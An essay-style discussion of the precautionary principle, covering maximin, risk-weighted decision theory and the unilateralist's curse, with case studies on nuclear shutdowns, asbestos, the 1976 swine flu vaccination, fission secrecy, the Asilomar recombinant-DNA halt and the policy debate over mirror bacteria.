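The soil microbe meets these conditions fairly well. The biologists' range of estimates was too wide to base a decision on reliably. The dependent strain guaranteed a benefit of $1.2 billion, so the ministry would be risking a staple crop for only another $0.8 billion. Without the dependent strain, playing safe would mean giving up the whole $2 billion, and the ministry could less easily claim to care little about the forgone gain. The case for maximin is therefore strongest when people have a decent alternative.

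Gardiner thinks that climate change also qualifies, because the economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein disagrees because he expects that eliminating the worst climate scenarios would make energy much more expensive and increase poverty, which people would care about a great deal. More generally, he suspects that Gardiner's conditions make maximin trivial, because people hardly need a special principle to justify removing a danger of catastrophe when it costs almost nothing. The interesting question is whether they should follow maximin when it is expensive.

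Many economists reject maximin because they think only someone with infinite aversion to risk would give up any gain, however large, to improve the worst case. Sunstein thinks this objection fails under true uncertainty, because it assumes that people have probabilities to weigh. Some economists reply that people always do, since their choices reveal them. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but this does not mean that the dogs know the odds. However, he concedes that complete uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often say at least that a risk lies between, for instance, 1% and 5%. The objection has some force in such cases, because maximin would have people give up almost anything to remove a danger they know to be small.

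Cost also matters because money spent on one hazard is not available for others. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and many other serious hazards, some of them 90% likely. If it followed maximin, it would spend on the catastrophes first, and dealing with even one of them might leave no money for the hazards that are almost certain to happen.

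Sunstein (2006), however, in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defended precautions against catastrophic worst cases, partly because people tend to underrate very large losses and politicians tend to put off costs whose benefits come much later. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, called the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but thought it could be attractive when the worst cases are extreme or nobody knows the odds.

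His 2024 essay turns this into a rough test that doesn't require probabilities. A regulator should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much she would lose by ruling it out. If a new technology could bring in $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst, banning it to avoid the loss would be foolish even if she knew nothing about the odds. If the worst case is a catastrophe and the alternative offers similar benefits, maximin makes sense. Sunstein admits that many cases fall in between and that decision theory cannot settle them. Where people face a catastrophe of unknown probability and cannot prudently wait to learn more, he considers strong protective measures reasonable, even at the risk of taking too many. He also wants regulators to consider the best cases, because a technology with an unknown chance of disaster may also have an unknown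 chance of extraordinary benefits.

It is possible to give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring everything else. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes this as an alternative to the precautionary principle. In ordinary expected value, a person starts from the worst outcome and adds the improvement that a better one would bring, multiplied by its probability. For a choice between a bad outcome and a good one, Buchak's formula is

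value = bad + *r*(*p*) × (good − bad)

where *p* is the probability of the good outcome and *r* expresses the person's attitude to risk. A cautious person might use *r*(*p*) = *p*². For the technology with a 96% chance of gaining 10 and a 4% chance of losing 200, this gives −200 + 0.9216 × 210, or about −6.5, where the ordinary calculation gave +1.6. A cautious person would turn it down. But she would accept if the gain rose above about 17, whereas someone following maximin would refuse at any price.

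Buchak thinks a wide range of attitudes to risk is reasonable for people choosing for themselves. When people choose for others whose attitudes they do not know, such as future generations, she argues that they should adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude. Her method needs probabilities, which nobody has under Gardiner's conditions. But it suits cases like the microbe better than maximin does if the ministry is willing to treat the biologists' range as rough information and test its decision at both ends of that range.

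### Tiny probabilities and the plausibility test

Critics worry that focusing on catastrophe would let far-fetched fears control every decision. Suppose somebody claims that a new brand of paint has a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending civilisation. Unrestricted maximin and the argument from infinite loss both forbid the paint. Even an ordinary expected-value calculation can count heavily against it if the future is big enough. If the end of civilisation would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, a one-in-a-trillion chance of it means an expected loss of 10,000 lives, and the paint looks deadlier than most real hazards. The same reasoning would rule out every other paint, and leaving the walls bare, because someone could invent an equally remote disaster for each.

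The usual reply is that only plausible threats require precautions. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, scholars who disagree about almost everything else in the precautionary principle seem to agree on this. Gardiner counts only "realistic" outcomes and credible threats. Taleb and colleagues answer the joke that precaution would require people to prepare for the Loch Ness monster by noting that the monster could do no harm beyond the lake. That answer doesn't work for the paint story, which does end in global ruin. They have a better reply to the suggestion that scratching one's nose might destroy the world, which is that life has survived trillions of such small disturbances in nature.

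Setting the test is much harder than agreeing to have one. Ignoring every risk below a fixed probability fits badly with Gardiner's argument because, as Sunstein notes, a regulator who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already judged its probability. Small risks also add up. If a government ignores every risk of ruin below 1 in 1,000 and then approves a thousand unrelated technologies that each carry a 1 in 10,000 risk, it has accepted a total risk of about 10%.

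Regulators could also require a mechanism that scientists find credible. That would rule out the paint story, but it would also have dismissed any worry about CFCs in 1930, when nobody had thought of the mechanism that mattered. Even when scientists have a mechanism in mind, the requirement may not settle the case. The physicists who studied whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere thought it extremely unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. A regulator would have stopped the test if a conceivable mechanism was enough to forbid it, but would have allowed it after deferring to the experts' estimate.

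A regulator can match the remedy to how plausible the threat is. A vague but catastrophic possibility may justify a few months of calculation or a laboratory experiment, which cost little, while good evidence of how the harm would occur may justify a ban. She still has to decide how much evidence is enough for each step. Requiring less evidence would catch more of the dangers that nobody yet understands, but it would also restrict more harmless technologies.

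## When restricting a technology carries its own risks

Restricting a harmless technology can hurt people, who may go without the protection it would have given them or turn to a worse substitute. Sunstein argues that once regulators count these dangers too, a strong precautionary principle gives them no guidance. He set out the argument in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) and developed it in a book, *Laws of Fear* (2005).

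### A rule that forbids everything

Sunstein's target is a version of the principle that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. The risk must be scientifically plausible, but only minimally. His argument runs as follows:

1. A strong precautionary principle forbids any option that might plausibly cause serious harm.
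2. Every option might plausibly cause serious harm, including restricting the technology and doing nothing.
3. The principle therefore forbids every option.

Only the second premise needs support, and Sunstein describes three ways restrictions do harm. They can withhold benefits, as when a regulator demands long trials of a new medicine and some patients die waiting for it. They can push people towards other dangers, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal. And they cost money, which may itself cause deaths, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. One estimate he cites is a death for every $7.25 million spent.

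A proposal to cut the arsenic allowed in American drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10 shows how these harms can make the principle contradict itself. The new limit would cost over $200 million a year and save between 5 and 112 lives. If every $7.25 million spent leads to one death, the spending could also cause about 28 deaths. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency added that when the cost of removing arsenic forced water companies to close, people dug wells that contained even more of it. A regulator who must avoid every plausible harm therefore could not adopt the new limit or keep the old one.

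Economists dispute the link between spending and deaths, and Sunstein says only that reasonable people believe in it. That is enough for his argument because the principle he is attacking accepts speculative evidence. His argument is therefore strongest against versions of the principle that require very little proof.

Many governments use a principle that forbids everything. Sunstein argues that they can do so because they notice only some of the risks. People feel a loss more sharply than a gain of the same size (loss aversion), so harm from a new drug troubles them more than the deaths of patients who could not get it. Many also believe that nature is benign, so they look for danger in new technology and overlook the disease or hunger that it might relieve. Governments guard against some risks more than others. For example, Europe has taken more precautions than the United States against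 hormones in beef, while the United States has taken more against mad cow disease in donated blood. Sunstein considers this selectivity inevitable because no society can take strong precautions against everything.

His account helps explain why the principle appeals to people, but it does not show that they are wrong to worry more about new dangers. They know roughly how much harm coal smoke does each year, but they may not know the worst that a new technology could do.

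The precautionary principle faces a dilemma when applied to technologies that do not yet exist. Suppose someone proposes halting nanotechnology research because self-copying machines might escape and multiply. A principle strong enough to stop the research would also forbid stopping it, because the research might prevent another catastrophe, such as a pandemic. A weaker principle would avoid the contradiction but give no reason to stop. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, makes a similar point about restricting AI, which has already helped with vaccine development. Likewise, a ban on solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) might leave people without a defence against severe warming. However, the catastrophes on each side need not be equally credible. If scientists can describe in detail how self-copying machines would escape, but nobody can say how nanotechnology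 research would stop a pandemic, a regulator has grounds for treating the two risks differently.

### Repairing the principle

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel complains that earlier writers had not adequately answered the objection. He answers it with the consistency test, which stopped the ministry's rule for the soil microbe from forbidding its own remedy.

This removes the contradiction, but a regulator can also pass the test by defining the damage narrowly. Under a rule against large releases of radiation, she can consistently recommend replacing nuclear plants with coal plants, because a coal plant cannot melt down. A rule against thousands of early deaths from any cause would forbid the coal plants. Both rules are consistent, so she has to decide which harms count before the principle can help her. Much of the disagreement about nuclear power is over which harms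 count.

Another repair is to apply the principle only when the threatened harm is of a higher order than any harm the restriction might do. The microbe is an easy case, because permanently losing a staple crop is far worse than paying more for fertiliser. But with arsenic, the possible deaths on the two sides are of the same order, so the principle doesn't apply. Sunstein regards this kind of amendment as sensible, but he points out that the more the principle is amended like this, the more it resembles ordinary cost-benefit analysis of regulation.

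Gardiner keeps more of the precautionary principle's force by limiting it to catastrophes, as do Taleb and his co-authors. Harms from restriction such as higher electricity bills and delayed medicines then don't trigger the principle, so it can support most restrictions without contradiction. But it wouldn't cover many serious hazards, including asbestos, which has killed a great many people without threatening humanity as a whole. The contradiction also returns when both acting and not acting could end in catastrophe, as some people fear with solar geoengineering.

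Defenders could also concede the logical objection and argue that the principle is still useful in practice. If officials tend to neglect distant or uncertain harms, a rule that favours caution might correct their bias. Sunstein finds this plausible in some settings, but notes that officials may equally neglect the people who would benefit from a new technology. Whether such a rule does more good than harm depends on how often regulators restrict too much, how often they act too late, and how serious each kind of mistake is.

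### Deaths after nuclear shutdowns

Japan stopped all its nuclear plants within 14 months of the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011. Imported fossil fuels replaced them, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Shutdown of nuclear after Fukushima caused more deaths than the accident itself* (2019). *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) used the price rise as a natural experiment to estimate how people respond to higher electricity prices, since the shutdown had caused it rather than changes in the weather or in people's health. The study found that people used less energy and that more of them died in very cold weather, when heating protects them.

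An earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), claimed that these deaths outnumbered the deaths from the accident. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, the same economists put the accident's toll at 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. They thought deaths from higher prices would probably exceed that total within four years if their estimates held for the whole country. The revised paper's abstract omits the comparison.

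The comparison was a poor guide to the decision in any case. Closing the other plants could not undo the accident, so the decision should have depended on how much harm those plants would have done if they had kept running. Four years of data are little help in estimating that harm, because serious accidents are rare. The accident's own toll is also hard to count for or against precaution. About 90% of it came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution, but some evacuees might have come to harm by staying. Sunstein raised a similar doubt about the Soviet decision to move 400,000 people after Chernobyl.

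Germany closed more than half of its nuclear capacity after Fukushima. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates the effects of the closures using hourly power plant records and machine learning. It finds that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly from deaths caused by local air pollution. It concludes that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile.

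By a rough calculation that leaves out nuclear waste, if a severe accident cost €500 billion, the closures would break even at the low estimate only if they removed a 1 in 170 chance of such an accident every year. At the high estimate, the chance would have to be about 1 in 60.

The estimates have changed considerably. Jarvis and colleagues (2019) had put the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes a figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year, also from an earlier version of the paper. These numbers imply a value of at least $7.6 million per death, so the total depends on how analysts value a life as well as on how many people die.

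Both teams studied sudden closures of working plants, which make the effects easier to measure. But sudden closures are probably among the most harmful ways to restrict a technology, because companies have already paid for the plants and have little time to build clean replacements. A slower phase-out, or a decision not to build new plants, might do much less damage.

### Asbestos and the cost of waiting

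Asbestos, a fibrous mineral that insulates well and resists fire, is the standard example of the opposite mistake, restricting a technology too late. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned in 1898 that its dust was harming workers. Britain introduced dust controls for asbestos factories in 1931. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that people who had worked with asbestos for many years had a high risk of lung cancer, but Britain did not ban the last type in common use until 1999. Asbestos also causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs that can take decades to appear, so people die long after their exposure ends.

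The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. According to a Dutch estimate cited in the European Environment Agency's study of asbestos, a ban in 1965, when the link with mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have spared some 34,000 of the roughly 52,600 victims projected for 1969 to 2030.

Even restricting asbestos carried some risk. When the US Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989, an appeals court objected that many of the likely substitutes were known to cause cancer. This was a good reason to check the substitutes, but it did little to justify the continued use of asbestos in products that had safer alternatives.

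The case studies in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* examine when the first credible warning appeared and what regulators then did or failed to do. These questions suit hazards that turned out to be real. But a government in 1898 would have received other warnings besides Deane's, some of them mistaken, and a collection of warnings that proved right cannot show how officials should have told sound warnings from mistaken ones. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but found none suitable for the first volume, published in 2001. The second volume acknowledged the gap and included a review of alleged false alarms.

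### Counting false alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner looked for false alarms by searching for phrases such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that someone had described as a false alarm. Only four met their criteria, which required that a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and that later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose that risk.

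| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| People raised an alarm, but regulators did not act | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
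| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin, an artificial sweetener |

The 88 cases that Hansen and Tickner review don't establish their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers. A few publications, several of them by critics of regulation, supplied most of the cases, so the review mainly shows that these critics chose poor examples. Comparing how often the two mistakes occur would require a representative sample of warnings, including those that regulators ignored. Some false alarms may also go unrecorded, because nobody complains about losing a product that a rule kept from being invented.

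Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm also excludes restrictions that address a real danger but do more harm than good, either because they are too strict or because they drive people to something worse. They classify such trade-offs separately, and they defend the halt in building American nuclear plants by pointing to accidents, radioactive waste and high costs. By their definition, the German closures would not count as a false alarm even if they killed 1,100 people a year.

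Regulators can sometimes avoid a trade-off by finding another option. Nitrites protect cured meat from the bacteria that cause botulism, but can also form substances that cause cancer. In 1978 American officials lowered the amount allowed in bacon and required producers to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks that reaction. These rules and other changes in the industry helped cut the nitrite left in cured meat to about a fifth of its earlier level without weakening protection against botulism. Sunstein's objection is weaker in a case like this, where neither a ban nor inaction was the best choice.

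Even when an alarm proves false, it can be hard to say that acting on it was a mistake. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, one of them fatally, with a flu strain resembling the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford chose to "gamble on the side of caution" and obtained $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the campaign that December over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. The disease had struck one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others.

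Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was clearly wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. But caution could have supported a different plan. One of the government's advisers, uneasy about putting foreign material into 200 million bodies, suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. A few members of the committee discussed the idea during a break and rejected it because they thought many people would already be ill by the time the doses arrived.

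## Temporary halts and the problem of other developers

The advisers who considered storing the swine flu vaccine were planning a single government programme, so a decision to wait would have delayed the vaccinations. Developers of a new technology are rarely in that position. When one stops, the others can continue, and people may face the same danger from a different source.

A moratorium, an agreed temporary halt, reduces danger only if the work stops and people use the time well. The work is more likely to stop when few developers can do it, because each additional developer could cause the agreement to fail. Those who stop also need a way to detect breaches, since a developer who suspects a rival of continuing in secret has a reason to start again. There must be something to learn during the halt, or everyone will face the same decision later with the same evidence. The participants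 also need to say what would end the halt. Otherwise, those who want to resume won't know what they have to show, and those who want a permanent ban can reject any evidence as insufficient.

These conditions are not equally strict. A halt can give people time to write rules even if they learn nothing about the danger during it, but it usually fails altogether if it doesn't meet the condition on the number of developers.

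### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that numbers matter even when every developer wants only what is best for everyone. Suppose a project would do more harm than good, and several developers each judge it separately. Most of them judge it correctly and leave it alone, but the project goes ahead if just one gets it wrong. If each of *N* developers has an independent probability *p* of wrongly judging the project safe, the probability that at least one proceeds is

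P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly proceeding, the chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With 20 developers it is 88%. The name "unilateralist's curse" comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. In a larger group, the average estimate tends to be more accurate but the most optimistic estimate tends to be further off, and the most optimistic developer decides whether the technology goes ahead.

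The calculation assumes that developers' errors are independent. If all 20 developers rely on the same flawed study, they will be right or wrong together, and the chance that someone proceeds stays near 10%. Real developers' errors are probably partly correlated, since they read the same journals but have different interests and temperaments.

As a remedy, Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone become less willing to do so. They might pool their evidence, though this doesn't always produce agreement. Each might also demand a larger expected benefit before acting, by asking how good the project would look if she knew she was its most optimistic judge. Or they might defer to the group, for example by voting, while remaining free to think the group mistaken. If five developers follow a majority vote, a harmful project goes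 ahead only when at least three misjudge it, which reduces the chance of it going ahead from 41% to just under 1%.

Requiring unanimity would not work as well, because one mistaken developer could block a good project. If each of five developers has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking a good project harmful, the chance that at least one vetoes it is again 41%.

Majority voting also blocks good projects when most people misjudge them. Suppose an idea is sound but so unfamiliar that each of five people has a 60% chance of thinking it harmful. The chance that it is tried is 92% if any of them may act alone, but 32% if they need a majority. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most others with access to them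 would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites the admission about mavericks as evidence against their position.

They reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, and that past societies were so hostile to dissent that a bias towards acting alone helped correct for it. Science now rewards people for being first, so the same bias may now do harm. This is plausible, but if so, deference is good advice only where people are already too ready to act. The objection is weakest when a mistaken action could not be undone, since a group that wrongly blocks a project can usually reconsider.

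It is also hard to say who should vote. Someone who decided years ago that a project was dangerous may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who can proceed favours the enthusiasts. It also excludes the people who would suffer the consequences. Deferring to national law avoids some of these difficulties but recreates the problem between countries, because the most permissive country can then decide for everyone else by going ahead.

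### Fission, 1939 to 1942

In January 1939 physicists in several countries learned that a uranium nucleus could split in two. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that if each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, it might start a chain reaction and perhaps make a bomb possible. He feared that Germany would build one first. In early February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who was working on the same question in Paris, and raised the idea of not publishing such results.

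By March both Szilard and Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University had found the neutrons. They sent their papers to a journal and asked it to delay publication. Joliot's team published its first result that month. When Szilard's allies cabled Paris to ask for restraint, the team replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because the American press had already heard about related work. The American papers appeared in mid-April. A week later Joliot's team published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons for each split, which was too high but strongly suggested that a chain reaction was possible. Within days, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about nuclear explosives, and a British physicist alerted his own government.

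Joliot's refusal was not reckless, since he had reason to think that the secret was already getting out, but it alone was enough to end the plan. Szilard also could not have known everyone he needed to persuade. In Poland, Joseph Rotblat had independently noticed the extra neutrons and, according to Bostrom and colleagues, vowed to tell no one. He correctly assumed that others were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told colleagues in Britain. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with triggering the British bomb project, which seems to give too little weight to the 1940 memorandum in which Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls showed how little uranium a bomb might need.

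Szilard's plan also differed from a moratorium in that he wanted physicists to stop publishing while he and his colleagues continued their experiments. A breach was easy to detect because it appeared in a journal, but outsiders could not see what went on inside a laboratory. The plan gave nobody time to study whether building a bomb was worth the danger, and it had no agreed end.

Secrecy worked better in the United States from 1940, when the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to review papers on fission before journals printed them. Fewer laboratories mattered by then, because Germany had occupied France and the British were keeping their own work secret. American scientists withheld the discovery of plutonium and Fermi's finding that pure graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe got a discouraging result from graphite that was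 probably impure, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Fermi's paper would have exposed the error, though historians disagree about how much the error mattered.

Secrecy only partly hid the work on fission and did not slow it down. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were building a bomb and urged Stalin to build one too.

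### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

Biologists who could join DNA from different organisms actually tried a halt. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after other scientists objected. By 1973 better methods had made such work possible in many laboratories.

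In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. The halt was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for an advisory committee and guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

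About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if scientists matched the containment to the estimated danger of each experiment. The NIH turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed facilities of the kind used for the deadliest germs. They also set levels of biological containment, which relied on weakened bacteria, such as a strain that needed nutrients it would not find in the human gut. For some experiments, scientists could work in a less secure laboratory if they used weaker bacteria. The guidelines prohibited a few kinds of experiment, including deliberately releasing modified organisms into the environment.

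The NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions. Researchers had found that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* survives poorly in the gut. They had also put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found them far less infectious than the virus itself.

The halt met the conditions fairly well. Many laboratories could do the experiments, but most depended on a few public funders. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that public agencies' decisions also help persuade privately funded scientists to follow them. The researchers were a small community in which news travelled, so breaches were easier to detect. In 1977, after the rules had replaced the halt, a team in San Francisco used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, and word got out within months.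 The 1974 letter also offered a way to end the halt, with a meeting only seven months off.

People learned little about the danger from the halt itself. Most of the reassuring evidence came later, from experiments under containment. The seven months produced an agreement on how to do those experiments. This was possible because scientists could study the hazard on a small scale in a laboratory without taking the whole risk, at least if the containment worked.

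Critics object that scientists defined the problem too narrowly. The organisers at Asilomar concentrated on laboratory accidents and set aside biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists had made public policy in private. The narrow agenda probably helped the scientists agree in a few days, but it also let the people who wanted to do the experiments decide which dangers counted. Omitting weapons was serious because the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme in those years to make them with the new methods, and gossip among colleagues did not help to detect it.

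Wider participation would not necessarily have stopped the research. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a board of local residents studied them. The board heard both sides for months, then recommended letting the work proceed with some extra safeguards.

### Mirror bacteria

The biologists of 1974 could already do the experiments that worried them, whereas nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium. Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" components, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Existing life could not evolve into one, because all these molecules would have to reverse at once.

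At first some biologists thought this would make mirror life safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recalls that Ed Regis and George Church, in *Regenesis*, imagined it as a self-contained system that would not interact with the rest of nature. In December 2024 Church was one of 38 scientists who reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), which argued that the same lack of interaction would remove most of what keeps bacteria in check. Similarly, the stability that made CFCs safe in the kitchen also made them harmful in the stratosphere.

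Their argument starts with the immune system, which detects bacteria largely by fitting its own molecules to theirs. Mirror molecules would mostly fail to fit, so the body might not start the later stages of its response. It would also struggle to cut mirror proteins into the fragments it uses to recognise an invader and make antibodies. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally clears them, but mirror bacteria might keep multiplying. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, compare this with two rare inherited conditions that each disable one part of the immune response. At least 40% of patients with these conditions die despite aggressive treatment, and mirror bacteria would probably evade more parts of the response than either condition disables. Animals and plants depend on similar recognition, so many species could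 be vulnerable.

Mirror bacteria could also escape the natural enemies of ordinary bacteria. Viruses called phages kill more bacteria than anything else, but they can reproduce only in a bacterium that can read their genes, and a mirror bacterium could not. Single-celled predators might swallow mirror bacteria but be unable to digest them.

The most obvious weakness in this account is that a mirror bacterium could not use most natural sugars. But some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and ordinary *E. coli* can live on them. Mirror bacteria might therefore grow slowly and still spread, as long as they died even more slowly. They could also evolve to use more of the available food.

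Much of this is inference. Cooper and Sweere acknowledge that some defences don't depend on handedness. White blood cells can swallow latex beads, for example, and a few existing antibiotics should still work. Nobody knows how far the working parts of the immune system would make up for the failing ones. According to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, on the news site KZ24, British government science advisers noted that reversed molecules might also make it harder for the bacteria to infect ordinary cells. Cooper and Sweere answer that growth alone could kill a host, even without the special tools most germs use to invade. Their account is careful, but neither is a neutral judge, because Cooper signed the 2024 warning and Sweere works for a fund concerned with mirror biology.

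Containment is less reassuring here than it was at Asilomar. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on an artificial nutrient, but someone else could then remove that dependence much more easily than the first team had made the organism. Treating patients would not clear the bacteria from soil and oceans. The benefits also look modest, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules, such as long-lasting drugs, without a living mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues therefore recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins, without restricting most work on mirror molecules.

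Several signatories were giving something up. Kate Adamala, the lead author, had been working towards a mirror cell and changed course after studying the risks, according to GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetic modification. Think Global Health reports that researchers, funders and policymakers have since signed a similar statement. But not all scientists agree. At a symposium in Japan described in *Mirror life at the crossroads*, one speaker presented estimates of the economic benefits, including new drugs and mirror silk, and *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* criticises the discussion for concentrating on the dangers.

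The United States Government (2026) went further than a recommendation on 20 July, when it issued a policy that bars federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. Researchers who fail to recognise and report prohibited work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, and universities that receive such funding must also report relevant work that others pay for. The policy does not prohibit privately funded research, because such a ban would need a new law. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favoured stricter oversight of dangerous pathogens, said that the policy as a whole could prove either too loose or too strict in practice. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report, includes his comment and states that no government had yet banned mirror life by law. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers have issued a warning, and specialists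 met in Singapore in late September, KZ24 reports. These steps establish a strong norm and rule out funding from one large source, but they do not impose a binding international halt.

The main advantage in the case of mirror bacteria is that it is still early. Slides in the National Academies' *Mirror life* (2025) put their creation 10 to 30 years away. Few teams could attempt it now, and no industry depends on it. This may be a rare escape from Collingridge's dilemma, because there is a plausible account of the harm before the technology is entrenched. Researchers can also study the risks without building anything dangerous. They can expose immune cells to mirror molecules, or grow ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients to see how a mirror bacterium might cope with ordinary nutrients.

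Detection is harder. Governments could monitor orders for mirror building blocks, as Adamala and her co-authors suggest, but *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Homeland Security News Wire's summary of work by the research organisation RAND, warns that there are few reliable early signs. As chemistry improves, more teams will be able to try, which will worsen the unilateralist's curse by raising the chance that at least one goes ahead. The conditions for ending the halt are also vague. The scientists named the kind of evidence that would change their minds, but not how much they would need or who would judge it.

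### If we stop, someone worse will do it

People who oppose a halt often argue that a responsible developer should continue because a less responsible one would otherwise take its place. In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams described one person facing a similar choice. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can take a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would do the work more enthusiastically. Williams thought that a theory on which George should simply take the job leaves out how much it matters that he would be doing something he thinks is wrong.

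Even someone who cares only about results needs several things to be true before accepting the argument. The rival must be likely to succeed if the first developer stops, the rival's version must be more dangerous, and going ahead must actually keep the rival out. If all that holds, and leaving benefits aside, going ahead is safer than stopping when

*a* < *q* × *b*

where *a* is the chance of disaster if the first developer builds the technology, *b* is the chance if the rival builds it, and *q* is the probability that the rival does so after the first developer stops. If the first developer's risk is 5% and the rival's is 10%, the rival must be more than 50% likely to step in.

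The last requirement is easy to overlook. Suppose the rival is 60% likely to step in if the first developer stops, so that stopping leaves a 6% risk, while the first developer's own project carries a 5% risk. If there is still a 40% chance that the rival builds its own version anyway, the combined risk of going ahead is about 8.8%, which is higher than the risk of stopping. The rival may well continue, since the first success shows that the technology can be built and often how to build it.

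Being first can still be valuable when a technology gives its owner the power to deter or defend against others. This was the argument for building an atomic bomb before Germany. But an escaped mirror bacterium would be just as dangerous whoever had made it, and a careful team that made one first would have done the hardest part of the work for everyone else. So the argument for going first fails for mirror bacteria, even if a rival is very likely to try to make them.

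The comparison with a "worse" rival is also suspect. If five developers each continue because they consider themselves the safest, at least four are mistaken. All five may be sincere, since each knows its own precautions better than anyone else's. The argument also covers only stopping alone and going ahead, and leaves out the possibility of getting the rival to stop too.

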